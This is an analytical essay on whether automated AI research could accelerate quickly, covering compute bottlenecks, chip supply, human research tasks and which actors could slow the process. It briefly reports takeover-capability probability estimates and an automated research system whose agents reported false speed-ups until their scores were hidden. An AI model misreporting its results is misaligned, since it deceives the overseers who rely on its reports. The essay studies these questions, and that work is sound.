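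If the ceiling were 5, any number of superintelligent researchers, thinking at any speed, could make AI software improve at most five times as fast as in 2025. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which puts σ between about 5/6 and 1. He argues that such researchers could stop unpromising experiments early, design more informative ones, make every part of the training code more efficient and come up with better ideas. Even if too few large experiments could be run, the shortage might not limit progress much if another route, such as better training data or better software around the model, needs fewer of them. But these are judgements about what superhuman researchers could do, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

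He concluded in 2025 that compute would probably not prevent the early stages of a software intelligence explosion but might well stop it later. He gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. AGI may require a much smaller improvement than that.

### Improvements that work only at large scale

Even perfectly chosen experiments would not remove a second limit, which comes from the training runs. Some new methods, such as the transformer, are scale-dependent, meaning they save more compute in larger runs. The "Chinchilla" rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data is another example. It is about as good as the older rule in a run of 10^20 calculations, but at least ten times as efficient in the largest recent runs.

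Most of the measured progress in pretraining seems to come from methods that help more at larger scales. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many innovations in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that those with the same benefit at every scale together gave less than a tenfold improvement, under 10% of the total they estimated up to 2025. Most of the rest came from the Chinchilla rule and the switch to the transformer, both of which helped more as training runs grew.

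Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses their results to estimate what would have happened if training runs had stopped growing. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold as companies scaled up their training runs. It would have risen only 155-fold in runs held at 10^18 calculations, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from the switch to the transformer, which companies can't repeat.

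These figures suggest roughly how much estimates of r are inflated when they credit researchers with the effect of larger training runs. On a logarithmic scale, a 155-fold gain is about half as large as a 21,400-fold one. Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.9 for language models brings it to just below 1, before accounting for scarce experiment compute. Scale-dependence also makes small experiments less useful, since a method that helps only in large runs will look like a failure in small ones. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, appeared in 2019 and at first seemed to offer little because the models of the time were too small to run short of memory. Conversely, according to a researcher who worked on GPT-4.5, many ideas look good in small tests and then disappoint in large ones.

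For these reasons Anson Ho, who wrote an essay for Epoch AI on what drives software progress, expects strong compute bottlenecks. Forecasters' models generally include the compute needed for experiments, but Ho knows of none that treats larger training runs as a source of software progress. If he is right that they are one, the need for larger runs could be the most important form of the bottleneck, because choosing experiments better wouldn't remove it. Researchers might find the ideal method and still need more chips to get its full benefit.

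The evidence for this is thin, however. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of up to about 10^18 calculations and extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Josephson found a similar pattern in a review of past innovations, but tested them only on a model with 165 million parameters, about a tenth the size of the full GPT-2. Both studies measured how well a model predicts text, and neither tested the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains. Those gains may depend on scale too, since a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the success, but nobody has measured how much. Ho himself notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation, and automated researchers could perhaps keep improving data without larger runs.

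Davidson now thinks the effect on r is small. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the size of the effect depends on how much the compared models differ in training compute. His example, which uses invented numbers, is a company that trains one model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The older methods would have needed 10^26 calculations to match the new model, so the company records an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. If it tested the new methods at the 2025 scale instead, it might find a gain of 2.5 times. The correction is about a quarter in logarithms, because training compute only tripled between the two models.

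The difference between a quarter and a half comes mostly from the length of the period compared. Published estimates of r use data from many years of rapidly growing training runs, so the larger correction seems to suit them better. A company that compares each model with the previous one would need only a small correction, but outsiders don't have those figures, and Davidson is guessing that companies measure progress this way.

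Past scale-dependence may also be partly a result of past growth. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected to keep building larger ones. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for a different kind of improvement. And if each increase in scale makes previously useless methods work, today's very large training runs may have left researchers with many methods that nobody has tried. Forethought therefore concludes that scale-dependence could make a software intelligence explosion either more or less likely, though the evidence for a slowdown is more direct.

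### What the doubling at Anthropic rules out

METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is the first real test of these views. To interpret it, Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort leads to better models.

He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of ordinary model progress produced a surprisingly large increase in labour. The third stage also looks somewhat stronger to him. He has changed his mind only slightly about the second stage, which scarce compute affects.

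On the most extreme view, extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster, and Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster. In the first version of the analysis, Davidson wrote that the doubling "rules out" the strong bottleneck views he had heard from economists, but six days later he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme of them. The weaker claim is easier to defend because hiring or faster growth in experiment compute could explain some of the change.

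The CES formula gives a rough idea of which values of σ remain plausible. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, and better methods previously accounted for half of all progress, AI now makes methods improve about 2.6 times as fast. With equal weights, this speedup requires the following amounts of labour.

| σ | Labour uplift needed today | Further speed-up possible on the same chips |
|---|---|---|
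| 0.5 | Impossible | – |
| 0.6 | 72 | 1.1 times |
| 0.7 | 13 | 1.9 times |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 times |
| 1 | 7 | No limit |

A σ of 0.5 or less, including the near-zero value from Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, doesn't fit. A σ of 0.6 would require a much larger uplift than Anthropic's staff report. The manufacturing figure of 0.7 would require an uplift of 13, close to the 12 in the staff polls, and would mean research at Anthropic was already running at more than half its maximum speed. At the bottom of METR's range, where AI makes methods improve only about 1.5 times as fast, even a σ of 0.5 is possible, with an uplift of about 3.

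So the result doesn't rule out the more moderate bottleneck views, which Davidson always found more plausible. Compute may limit research to several times today's speed, and a company that has only doubled its pace might not have noticed the limit. METR expected no serious bottleneck in the coming year, but it was not confident. The result is also weak evidence about methods that depend on scale, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout.

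The next large increase in research labour should be more informative. If the uplift grows from 10 to 100, research goes from 2.4 to 3.7 times its original pace if σ is 0.7, and from 3.2 to 10 times if σ is 1.

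## How much new hardware could arrive in time to matter?

AI companies add chips every month, though most arguments about a fast transition treat the stock as fixed. How much the new chips matter depends on how long the transition takes. New hardware might contribute as much as better software over three years, but almost every chip that could arrive within six months is already in production.

### From a chip design to a working data centre

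Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few other companies design the chips that train and run AI models. Nearly all of them rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes how the chips are made. TSMC makes the logic die, the part that does the calculations, on a silicon wafer. It then packages the die with high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The most complex machines in chip factories come from one Dutch company, ASML. The slowest of these steps limits how fast output can grow.

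A new chip design takes years to develop, so a company in a hurry has to order an existing one. The production times below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the construction time for data centres comes from its *AI data centers*. The fab construction time comes from *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) by CNAS, a research institute in Washington.

| Stage | Timing for a chip in production | Time to add capacity |
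|---|---|---|
| Logic die | 10 to 16 weeks before the chip ships | 2 to 4 years for a new fab, sometimes longer |
| High-bandwidth memory | At least 8 weeks before the chip ships | Several years for a new fab |
| Packaging | About 8 weeks before the chip ships | Capacity was due to grow about 40% in 2026 |
| Installation | A few weeks to 3 months after delivery | – |
| Data centre, with its power supply | Has to be ready when the chips arrive | Under 2 years for the largest sites |

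The range for installation comes from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), CoreWeave needed about three months to install new chips in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. A logic die that TSMC finishes today will therefore be working in a data centre in roughly three to seven months.

A company that wanted extra chips would first have to find spare production capacity. Since late 2025, TSMC has run the lines that make the most advanced AI chips at or above their planned capacity, partly by putting off maintenance. CNAS reports that by May 2026, customers had booked the next generation of lines through 2028, as well as the entire output of an Arizona plant that TSMC had not begun to build.

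TSMC could also switch lines from phone chips to AI chips, which is much quicker than building a fab. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, so there is plenty to convert. But they used more than 90% of the packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, and more logic dies would be of little use without more of both. Memory makers can convert lines too, but a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Long contracts also tie up much of the capacity at every stage.

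### How fast the stock of chips is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. In October 2026, it reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed a little further since, though that could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips reaches customers in large numbers.

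The leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of about fourfold a year. Anthropic's spending on computing is now growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The laboratories can grow faster than the world total because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half.

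To convert an annual growth factor g into growth over m months, raise it to the power m/12:

growth over m months = g^(m/12)

If computing power triples each year, it grows by a factor of 3^0.5, or about 1.7, in six months. At OpenAI's fourfold annual rate, it doubles in that time.

In the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights for labour and compute, 1.7 times the compute makes research only about 1.3 times as fast, or 1.4 times if compute has a weight of two-thirds. Even this would not accelerate progress, because today's pace already depends on the number of chips growing at about that 1.7-fold rate. Hardware would speed progress up only if the number of chips grew faster than usual.

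However, computing capacity can grow in large jumps. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments in one quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI's total capacity nine months earlier. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. A company that developed a human-level model just before opening a large site could therefore have much more than 1.7 times as many chips within six months, while one that had just opened a site might have a much smaller increase.

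The number of AI agents that new chips can run may also grow faster than raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Six months of such growth in agent capacity would allow about twice as many automated researchers, though not twice as many experiments.

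### Getting more out of the same chips

Companies get more out of each chip every month, and recently this has mattered more than the growth in the number of chips. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In an example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

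Cheaper hardware accounts for some of the fall. Computation per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, which is about a 1.3-fold increase each year. Dividing the 13-fold annual fall by 1.3 leaves a roughly tenfold annual fall from everything else, mainly better models and better ways of running them.

| Source of the gain | In a year | In 3 months | In 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's AI computing power, 2025 | 3 times | 1.3 | 1.7 |
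| OpenAI's computing power, 2024–2025 | 4 times | 1.4 | 2 |
| Falling cost of a given score | 13 times | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Falling cost, without cheaper chips | About 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 |

If costs kept falling at this rate, a company could run about three times as many copies of its first human-level model after six months without buying any chips. With 1.7 times the chips as well, it could run more than five times as many.

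The tenfold figure probably overstates the gains from software, though. Prices also fall when competition reduces companies' profits, which doesn't let a chip do any more work. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an analysis in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. At 3.2-fold a year, six months would bring 1.8 times as many copies, about the same gain as from new hardware. These figures also measure the cost of running models, whereas experiments mostly involve training them, and the cost of training may not fall at the same rate.

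### Moving chips from customers to research

A company could also get more computing power for research by taking it from its customers. Epoch AI's figures suggest that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Switching off every product would immediately double the computing power for research, equal to six months of growth at OpenAI's past rate. Moving half of the customers' chips would increase it by 50%. Cutting final training runs would free up much less. If they take a tenth of the research budget, as one estimate for 2024 suggests, cancelling all of them would leave 11% more for other research.

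These gains can happen only once, and they cost a company revenue that would help buy its next chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so a company that moved chips to research would be turning away business. The shortage could instead lead companies to cut research, which CNAS lists among the ways they might cope.

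Renting computing power from other companies may be a better option. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 alone added a quarter. More than half of the world's AI computing power probably belongs to users outside the five leading laboratories. A company that used an eighth of the world's supply would triple its capacity if it could rent another quarter of that supply, and it wouldn't have to wait for TSMC to make new chips. But the current users have contracts and would bid against it. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though no one had a human-level model to run.

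### What the spending of 2026 can deliver in 2027

In the spring, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AI. Only part of this money buys chips. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), some of it pays for maintaining existing systems, and some for data-centre leases and power contracts that provide capacity later.

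The supply of chips in 2027 depends more on what TSMC and the memory makers spent in earlier years than on new spending that year. After losses in the slump that followed the pandemic, they cautiously kept their capital spending in 2023 and 2024 below its 2022 level. They are now investing heavily, but most of the new fabs will not be ready in 2027. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030. A sudden rush of money in 2027 would therefore affect who got the chips, and at what price, more than how many were made.

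The laboratories' plans imply that growth will continue but not accelerate. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power supply will grow 2.5-fold a year. With more efficient chips, its computing power would grow a little over threefold a year. Even this pace will be hard to sustain for long. Epoch AI calculates that, once the leading laboratories can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold growth a year would require capital spending to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion.

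Electricity could become the main limit again if the chip shortage eases in 2027, and some companies might not have enough power to run the chips they buy. CNAS describes power as the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, before chips became scarcer in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. Chips become about 30–40% more energy-efficient each year, so tripling the world's AI computing power in a year would require somewhat more than twice the electricity. That would add 35 to 40 gigawatts, and the next year's increase would be larger.

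When a town refuses a permit for a data centre, it blocks a site that might have opened a year or two later. The large sites due to open in early 2027 are already under construction, so local opposition is more likely to reduce supply in 2028 and after. It would matter much more to a transition that took years than to one that began next spring and ended by autumn.

### Could AI speed up the supply of chips?

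AI could improve chip designs so that TSMC gets more computing power from each wafer. This is the quicker of the two ways AI could add to its own hardware, because it needs no new fabs. Google reported in 2024 that its AlphaChip system had laid out parts of several generations of TPUs, though other researchers have disputed whether its layouts are better than those produced by conventional software. Layout is also only a small part of chip design.

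A better chip design doesn't speed up the chips already in data centres. Suppose AI made design improve five times as fast, so that computation per dollar doubled every six months instead of every two and a half years. Six months into the transition, engineers would have a design that offered twice the computation per dollar, but no working chips based on it. They would still have to test the design, and TSMC would have to manufacture it. Since even an existing design takes three to seven months to get from a finished logic die to a working data centre, the first benefits would probably come about a year after the start. They would then spread only as fast as new chips replaced or outnumbered old ones. Some gains will also be harder to repeat. Designers have made chips much faster by using less precise numbers, and Epoch AI thinks they have little room left to go further.

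AI could also expand chip production, by helping to build and run fabs or by earning the money to pay for them. In an online discussion, Greenblatt and Mallen consider what it would take for AI to raise the output of computing power more than tenfold above its existing trend. They imagine OpenAI selling its AI's labour to ASML to speed up chip manufacturing, but expect the need to build new fabs to slow progress. Even if AI halved the usual construction time, a fab would take one to two years. Running existing fabs harder would add little in the meantime, because TSMC's most advanced lines are already full. The one-to-two-year estimate is based on current lead times, and nobody yet knows how much AI would shorten construction.

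Greenblatt and Mallen doubt that progress would have to wait for the new fabs. If AI that beats top experts arrives before 2040, they think it about 75% likely that a leading developer could build AI capable of taking over the world without first using AI to expand production on that scale. They think it about 60% likely that such AI would actually be built before the expansion. The chance of reaching AGI without the expansion should be higher, since AGI requires less capability than taking over the world. These are personal estimates that the two expected to revise, and they depend heavily on whether software can improve fast enough on its own, which Greenblatt thought only about 50% likely.

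### Which chips would a six-month transition use?

A six-month transition would have to run almost entirely on chips already installed or ordered when it began. The leading company's supply could still grow during that time. If its stock doubled on schedule and it moved half of the chips serving customers to research, its computing power for research would triple. With equal weights for labour and compute, that would make research about 1.7 times as fast. But most of this gain comes from growth that the present pace of research already depends on. Only the transfer from customers would be new, and it would make research about 1.2 times as fast. If the company could also rent enough chips to triple its capacity, research would speed up by another factor of 1.7.

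To fit years of progress into six months, a company would have to rely mainly on automated labour and better software, because new hardware would do little to ease the limits on experiments. Over a year, hardware already on firm order and half-built data centres would make a larger difference. After two to four years, fabs that companies started building in response to AI's achievements could also help. If software progress faded before reaching AGI, new chips would still add computing power. If the world's total tripled each year, it would be 27 times as large after three years.

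## Which parts of AI research still need people?

If few extra chips can arrive within six months, a transition in that time would have to come mostly from extra research labour. By late 2026, AI does much of the hands-on research at the leading laboratories, while people choose the problems and decide which results to believe. How much this human work slows the rest of the research depends on its size and how quickly it shrinks.

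### Who does what in late 2026

Anthropic divides model development into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, keeping the computing infrastructure running and overseeing training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. The table splits the work more finely, using the AI Security Institute's primer and what Anthropic disclosed in the spring.

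| Task | Who mostly does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a direction | People | People set the priorities, and Claude's judgement about goals is still much weaker |
| Designing experiments | People and AI | In some projects, agents propose and test their own ideas |
| Writing code | AI, with people directing and reviewing | Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May |
| Running experiments | AI | Claude matches or beats skilled people when the experiment is well specified |
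| Debugging | AI, with some help | Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May |
| Interpreting results | AI and people | Agents analyse the data, and people judge which results to pursue |
| Deciding what enters the next training run | People | AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training |

The last row is partly an inference from METR's assessment of Anthropic, since laboratories say little about how they make these decisions.

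Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude graded the results. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested settings one by one, found the obscure debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally have taken two to three days.

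The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D* already expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

Measuring how much of the whole job AI has taken over is harder. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of more than sixty research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated its automation. Anthropic released only the totals, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The best-known total is Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026).

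Weighting by staff time makes that 26% hard to interpret. A task that AI has completely taken over uses hardly any staff time, so it barely counts in a total weighted by current hours. If Anthropic used current hours, Claude's share of the work people did two years ago would be larger than 26%.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" on schedule. Its next target is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, by the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), reports both targets and notes that people still set the goals, evaluations and budgets. An intern usually works on a problem that somebody else has picked, so OpenAI seems to have given itself 18 months to get from carrying out research to directing it. OpenAI met the first target by its own account, and the second is a goal rather than a forecast.

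### Why a small human share can hold up everything

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share h of the work stays at human speed and AI does the rest s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a project needs 100 days of work, and people spend ten of them deciding what to do and whether to trust the results. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, that work takes nine days and the whole project takes 19, making it about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, people would still need their ten days, so the project could go at most ten times as fast.

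| Share left at human speed | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

These are speed-ups of research labour. Progress itself would speed up less, because experiments also need chips.

Anthropic's 26% can't account for all of the labour uplift there. By the formula, if Claude did 26% of the old workload instantly and gave no help with the rest, labour would be only 1.35 times as productive. Every estimate of the uplift is well above that, so much of the benefit must come from tasks that people still lead and do faster with AI.

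Anthropic imagines a future in which people still set directions but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By Amdahl's law, people could then do at most 1% of the original work in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Anthropic currently describes direction-setting as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. A 5% share would allow at most a twentyfold speed-up, which is large but far short of a hundredfold.

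Automation can also create human work. After the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic, people would need eight times as long to review all of it. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up, so it now has Claude check proposed changes first. In a test on old code, Claude flagged only about a third of the bugs that had gone on to cause incidents on claude.ai.

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) counts AI research as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. A much earlier milestone, adequacy, comes when AI can make any progress at all by itself. As long as one essential task needs a person, firing everyone would stop the work, even at a laboratory that is very fast with its staff and where that task is only 1% of the total.

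### What changes when the human share keeps shrinking

Amdahl's law sets a fixed limit on the speedup only if the share of work that needs people is fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, models a share that can shrink. In this model, better AI makes automated tasks cheaper and also becomes able to do tasks that only people could do before.

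Tadepalli's ceiling is more general than Amdahl's:

maximum research labour = (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) times what people could do alone

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, not between labour and chips. If σ is zero, every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. If σ is higher, a laboratory can partly make up for scarce human judgement with more of what AI does well, for example by testing ten ideas when nobody has time to work out which is best. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, a human share of one-tenth gives a ceiling of about 370, compared with 10 under Amdahl's law. Reaching that ceiling would take unlimited AI labour. The value of σ also comes from models of the wider economy, and nobody has measured it for AI research.

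To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length, called its time horizon, and no longer tasks. The human share then depends on how much research work lies in long tasks. Tadepalli fitted a curve to the human completion times of 96 tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. On that curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The table starts from an arbitrary human share of one-half.

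| Doublings of the time horizon | Share only people can do | Ceiling if σ is 0 (Amdahl's law) | Ceiling if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 61 |
| 2 | 8% | 12 | 620 |
| 3 | 3% | 30 | 6,400 |

The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, three doublings take 13 months. But Tadepalli attributes only 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. If the stock of chips stayed fixed and research didn't speed up, each doubling would take about nine months, and three would take more than two years.

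A rising ceiling is not enough for lasting acceleration, because ideas also get harder to find. Tadepalli calculates two returns to research, both of which must be above 1. They measure how many times the efficiency of AI labour and the human ceiling double for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The efficiency return is much like the r of earlier estimates. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, the return that measures the ceiling. At these values, doubling research effort makes AI labour about 2.1 times as efficient, just over the twofold gain needed to keep the process going, and raises the ceiling elevenfold.

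All the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in 7%. On these assumptions, the tasks that only people can do would prevent lasting acceleration in about one draw in seven. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the ranges came from noisy, mostly older data.

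The result does not depend much on σ. If σ is zero, as in Amdahl's law, the central estimates still give a capability return of about 1.35. The distribution of task lengths matters more. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, where more of the work lies in very long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. If σ is also zero, the capability return falls to 0.54, and the human share would shrink too slowly.

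The model's weakest assumption is that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Deciding to abandon a research direction might take an experienced person ten minutes, and current AI could still do it badly. METR also chose its tasks to be measurable, so they involve little of the judgement still left to people. If AI doesn't acquire that judgement as its time horizon grows, the human share could fall quickly to 5 or 10% and then stay there, and Amdahl's fixed ceiling would apply after all. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and it can represent AI with better research taste than any person only as a gain in efficiency.

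### Can agents tell which ideas are worth pursuing?

Agents do best when they can try many ideas and use a score to see which one worked. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had about a week, and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, designing every experiment themselves. They worked a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the best method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

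Choosing the next step before any results are in is a different skill, and Anthropic has found some improvement in it. The company collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A copy of Claude that knew how the session had ended then compared the model's choice with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The rise is more informative than either number because Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly, which put them at a disadvantage. However, the judge was also a Claude model and could share the tested models' biases.

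An agent that is bad at choosing ideas can still succeed by testing a hundred and keeping the best one, as long as the tests need few resources and the score is reliable. The startup Weco used this approach in AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrote the code of another that does machine-learning research. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the system ran unattended for eight days and 100 rounds. It rejected about 90% of the proposed changes, and the final version beat one that engineers had tuned by hand for two years. But when Weco put an improved agent in charge of the rewriting, the system reached good results sooner and its final results were no better. Early versions also reported false speed-ups, so Weco kept the agents from seeing the scores that determined which versions to keep.

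Trial and error has limits even on a well-defined problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's benefit, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These results are early and cover only one method, but inventing a training method is closer to the core of AI research than speeding up existing code.

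AI systems with weak research taste need to run more experiments, and the compute for experiments is already scarce. A laboratory can test a hundred ideas on small models, but it can't carry out a hundred frontier training runs to find the best combination of methods. Since small tests can mislead, somebody has to decide which results to trust. That decision may be among the last that companies hand over to AI, because a wrong choice wastes months of computing.

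### Does taste limit AI to a twofold speed-up?

Around the start of 2025, some sceptics argued that AI short of AGI might double the productivity of research staff but could not increase it tenfold. They reasoned that a few senior people do the decisive work by picking a handful of approaches from many ideas. Those people need time to think, to talk to one another and to see the results of major experiments. In the sceptics' view, AI could write the code for those experiments faster but could not choose among the ideas, and a company that only needed more staff could have hired more engineers.

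Others replied at the time that engineering makes up most of the labour, and that companies compete as hard for fast engineers as for scientists. Anthropic now argues similarly that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but its recent record gives it some support.

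By Amdahl's law, a twofold limit means that half of the work stays at human speed. This looks too pessimistic, because Anthropic's pace appears to have doubled while people were still choosing the directions. Redwood Research guessed in April that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight times. If AI caused most of the doubling, it has already sped up people's work by much more than the supposed limit. The limit could hold only near the bottom of METR's range, where the labour uplift would be little more than 2.

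If labour uplift is now about 7, Amdahl's law implies that at most a seventh of the old workload is still done at human speed. If σ is 0.61, that limit rises to 47%, because extra AI work would partly make up for the slow human work. We can therefore infer little from the doubling about how much human work is left, or how soon it will begin to hold everything else back.

Research taste mainly affects when the step from a human-level model to AGI can start. A human-level model, as defined here, judges ideas about as well as a good researcher, so a laboratory that has one no longer needs people for that work, although it may choose to keep them in charge. If AI's taste improves slowly, that model arrives later. In the meantime, AI with excellent execution and mediocre judgement would keep finding improvements, so some of the progress that people expect after the threshold would happen before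 it. Exceptional judgement would still be scarce after the threshold. A million copies of a good researcher might make worse choices than the few people who now decide what goes into a frontier training run, and because chips would limit their experiments, they could not avoid every mistake by testing.

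## Could companies, suppliers or governments hold the process back?

A laboratory with a human-level model would no longer need people to do its research, but it would still need its leaders to use the model to develop its successor, data-centre owners to keep the chips running, and governments to allow the work. Any group that wanted to slow a transition of months would have to withhold its cooperation quickly. The table gives rough estimates of how soon each group could slow the transition.

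| Actor | What it controls | How soon research would slow | Main reason not to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory leaders | Which models work on the next one | Days | Rivals could overtake them |
| Laboratory staff | Research judgement and upkeep | Days, with less effect as AI takes over | Many would have to act together |
| Data-centre hosts | Chips already running | Days | Contracts and lost revenue |
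| Chip and equipment makers | Future chips | Months | Lost sales |
| Investors | New money | Probably years, for a company with large reserves | Lost returns |
| Governments | Laws, export permits and emergency orders | Days for an order, much longer for a law | Fear of falling behind other countries |

### Staff, hosts and investors

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Staff could also stop work, though they have most of their leverage before the human-level model arrives. A walkout now would do great damage, because people still choose the research directions and decide what goes into a training run. Once research met Cotra's test for full automation, a walkout would slow it by less than 25%, which would stretch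 a six-month transition to eight months at most.

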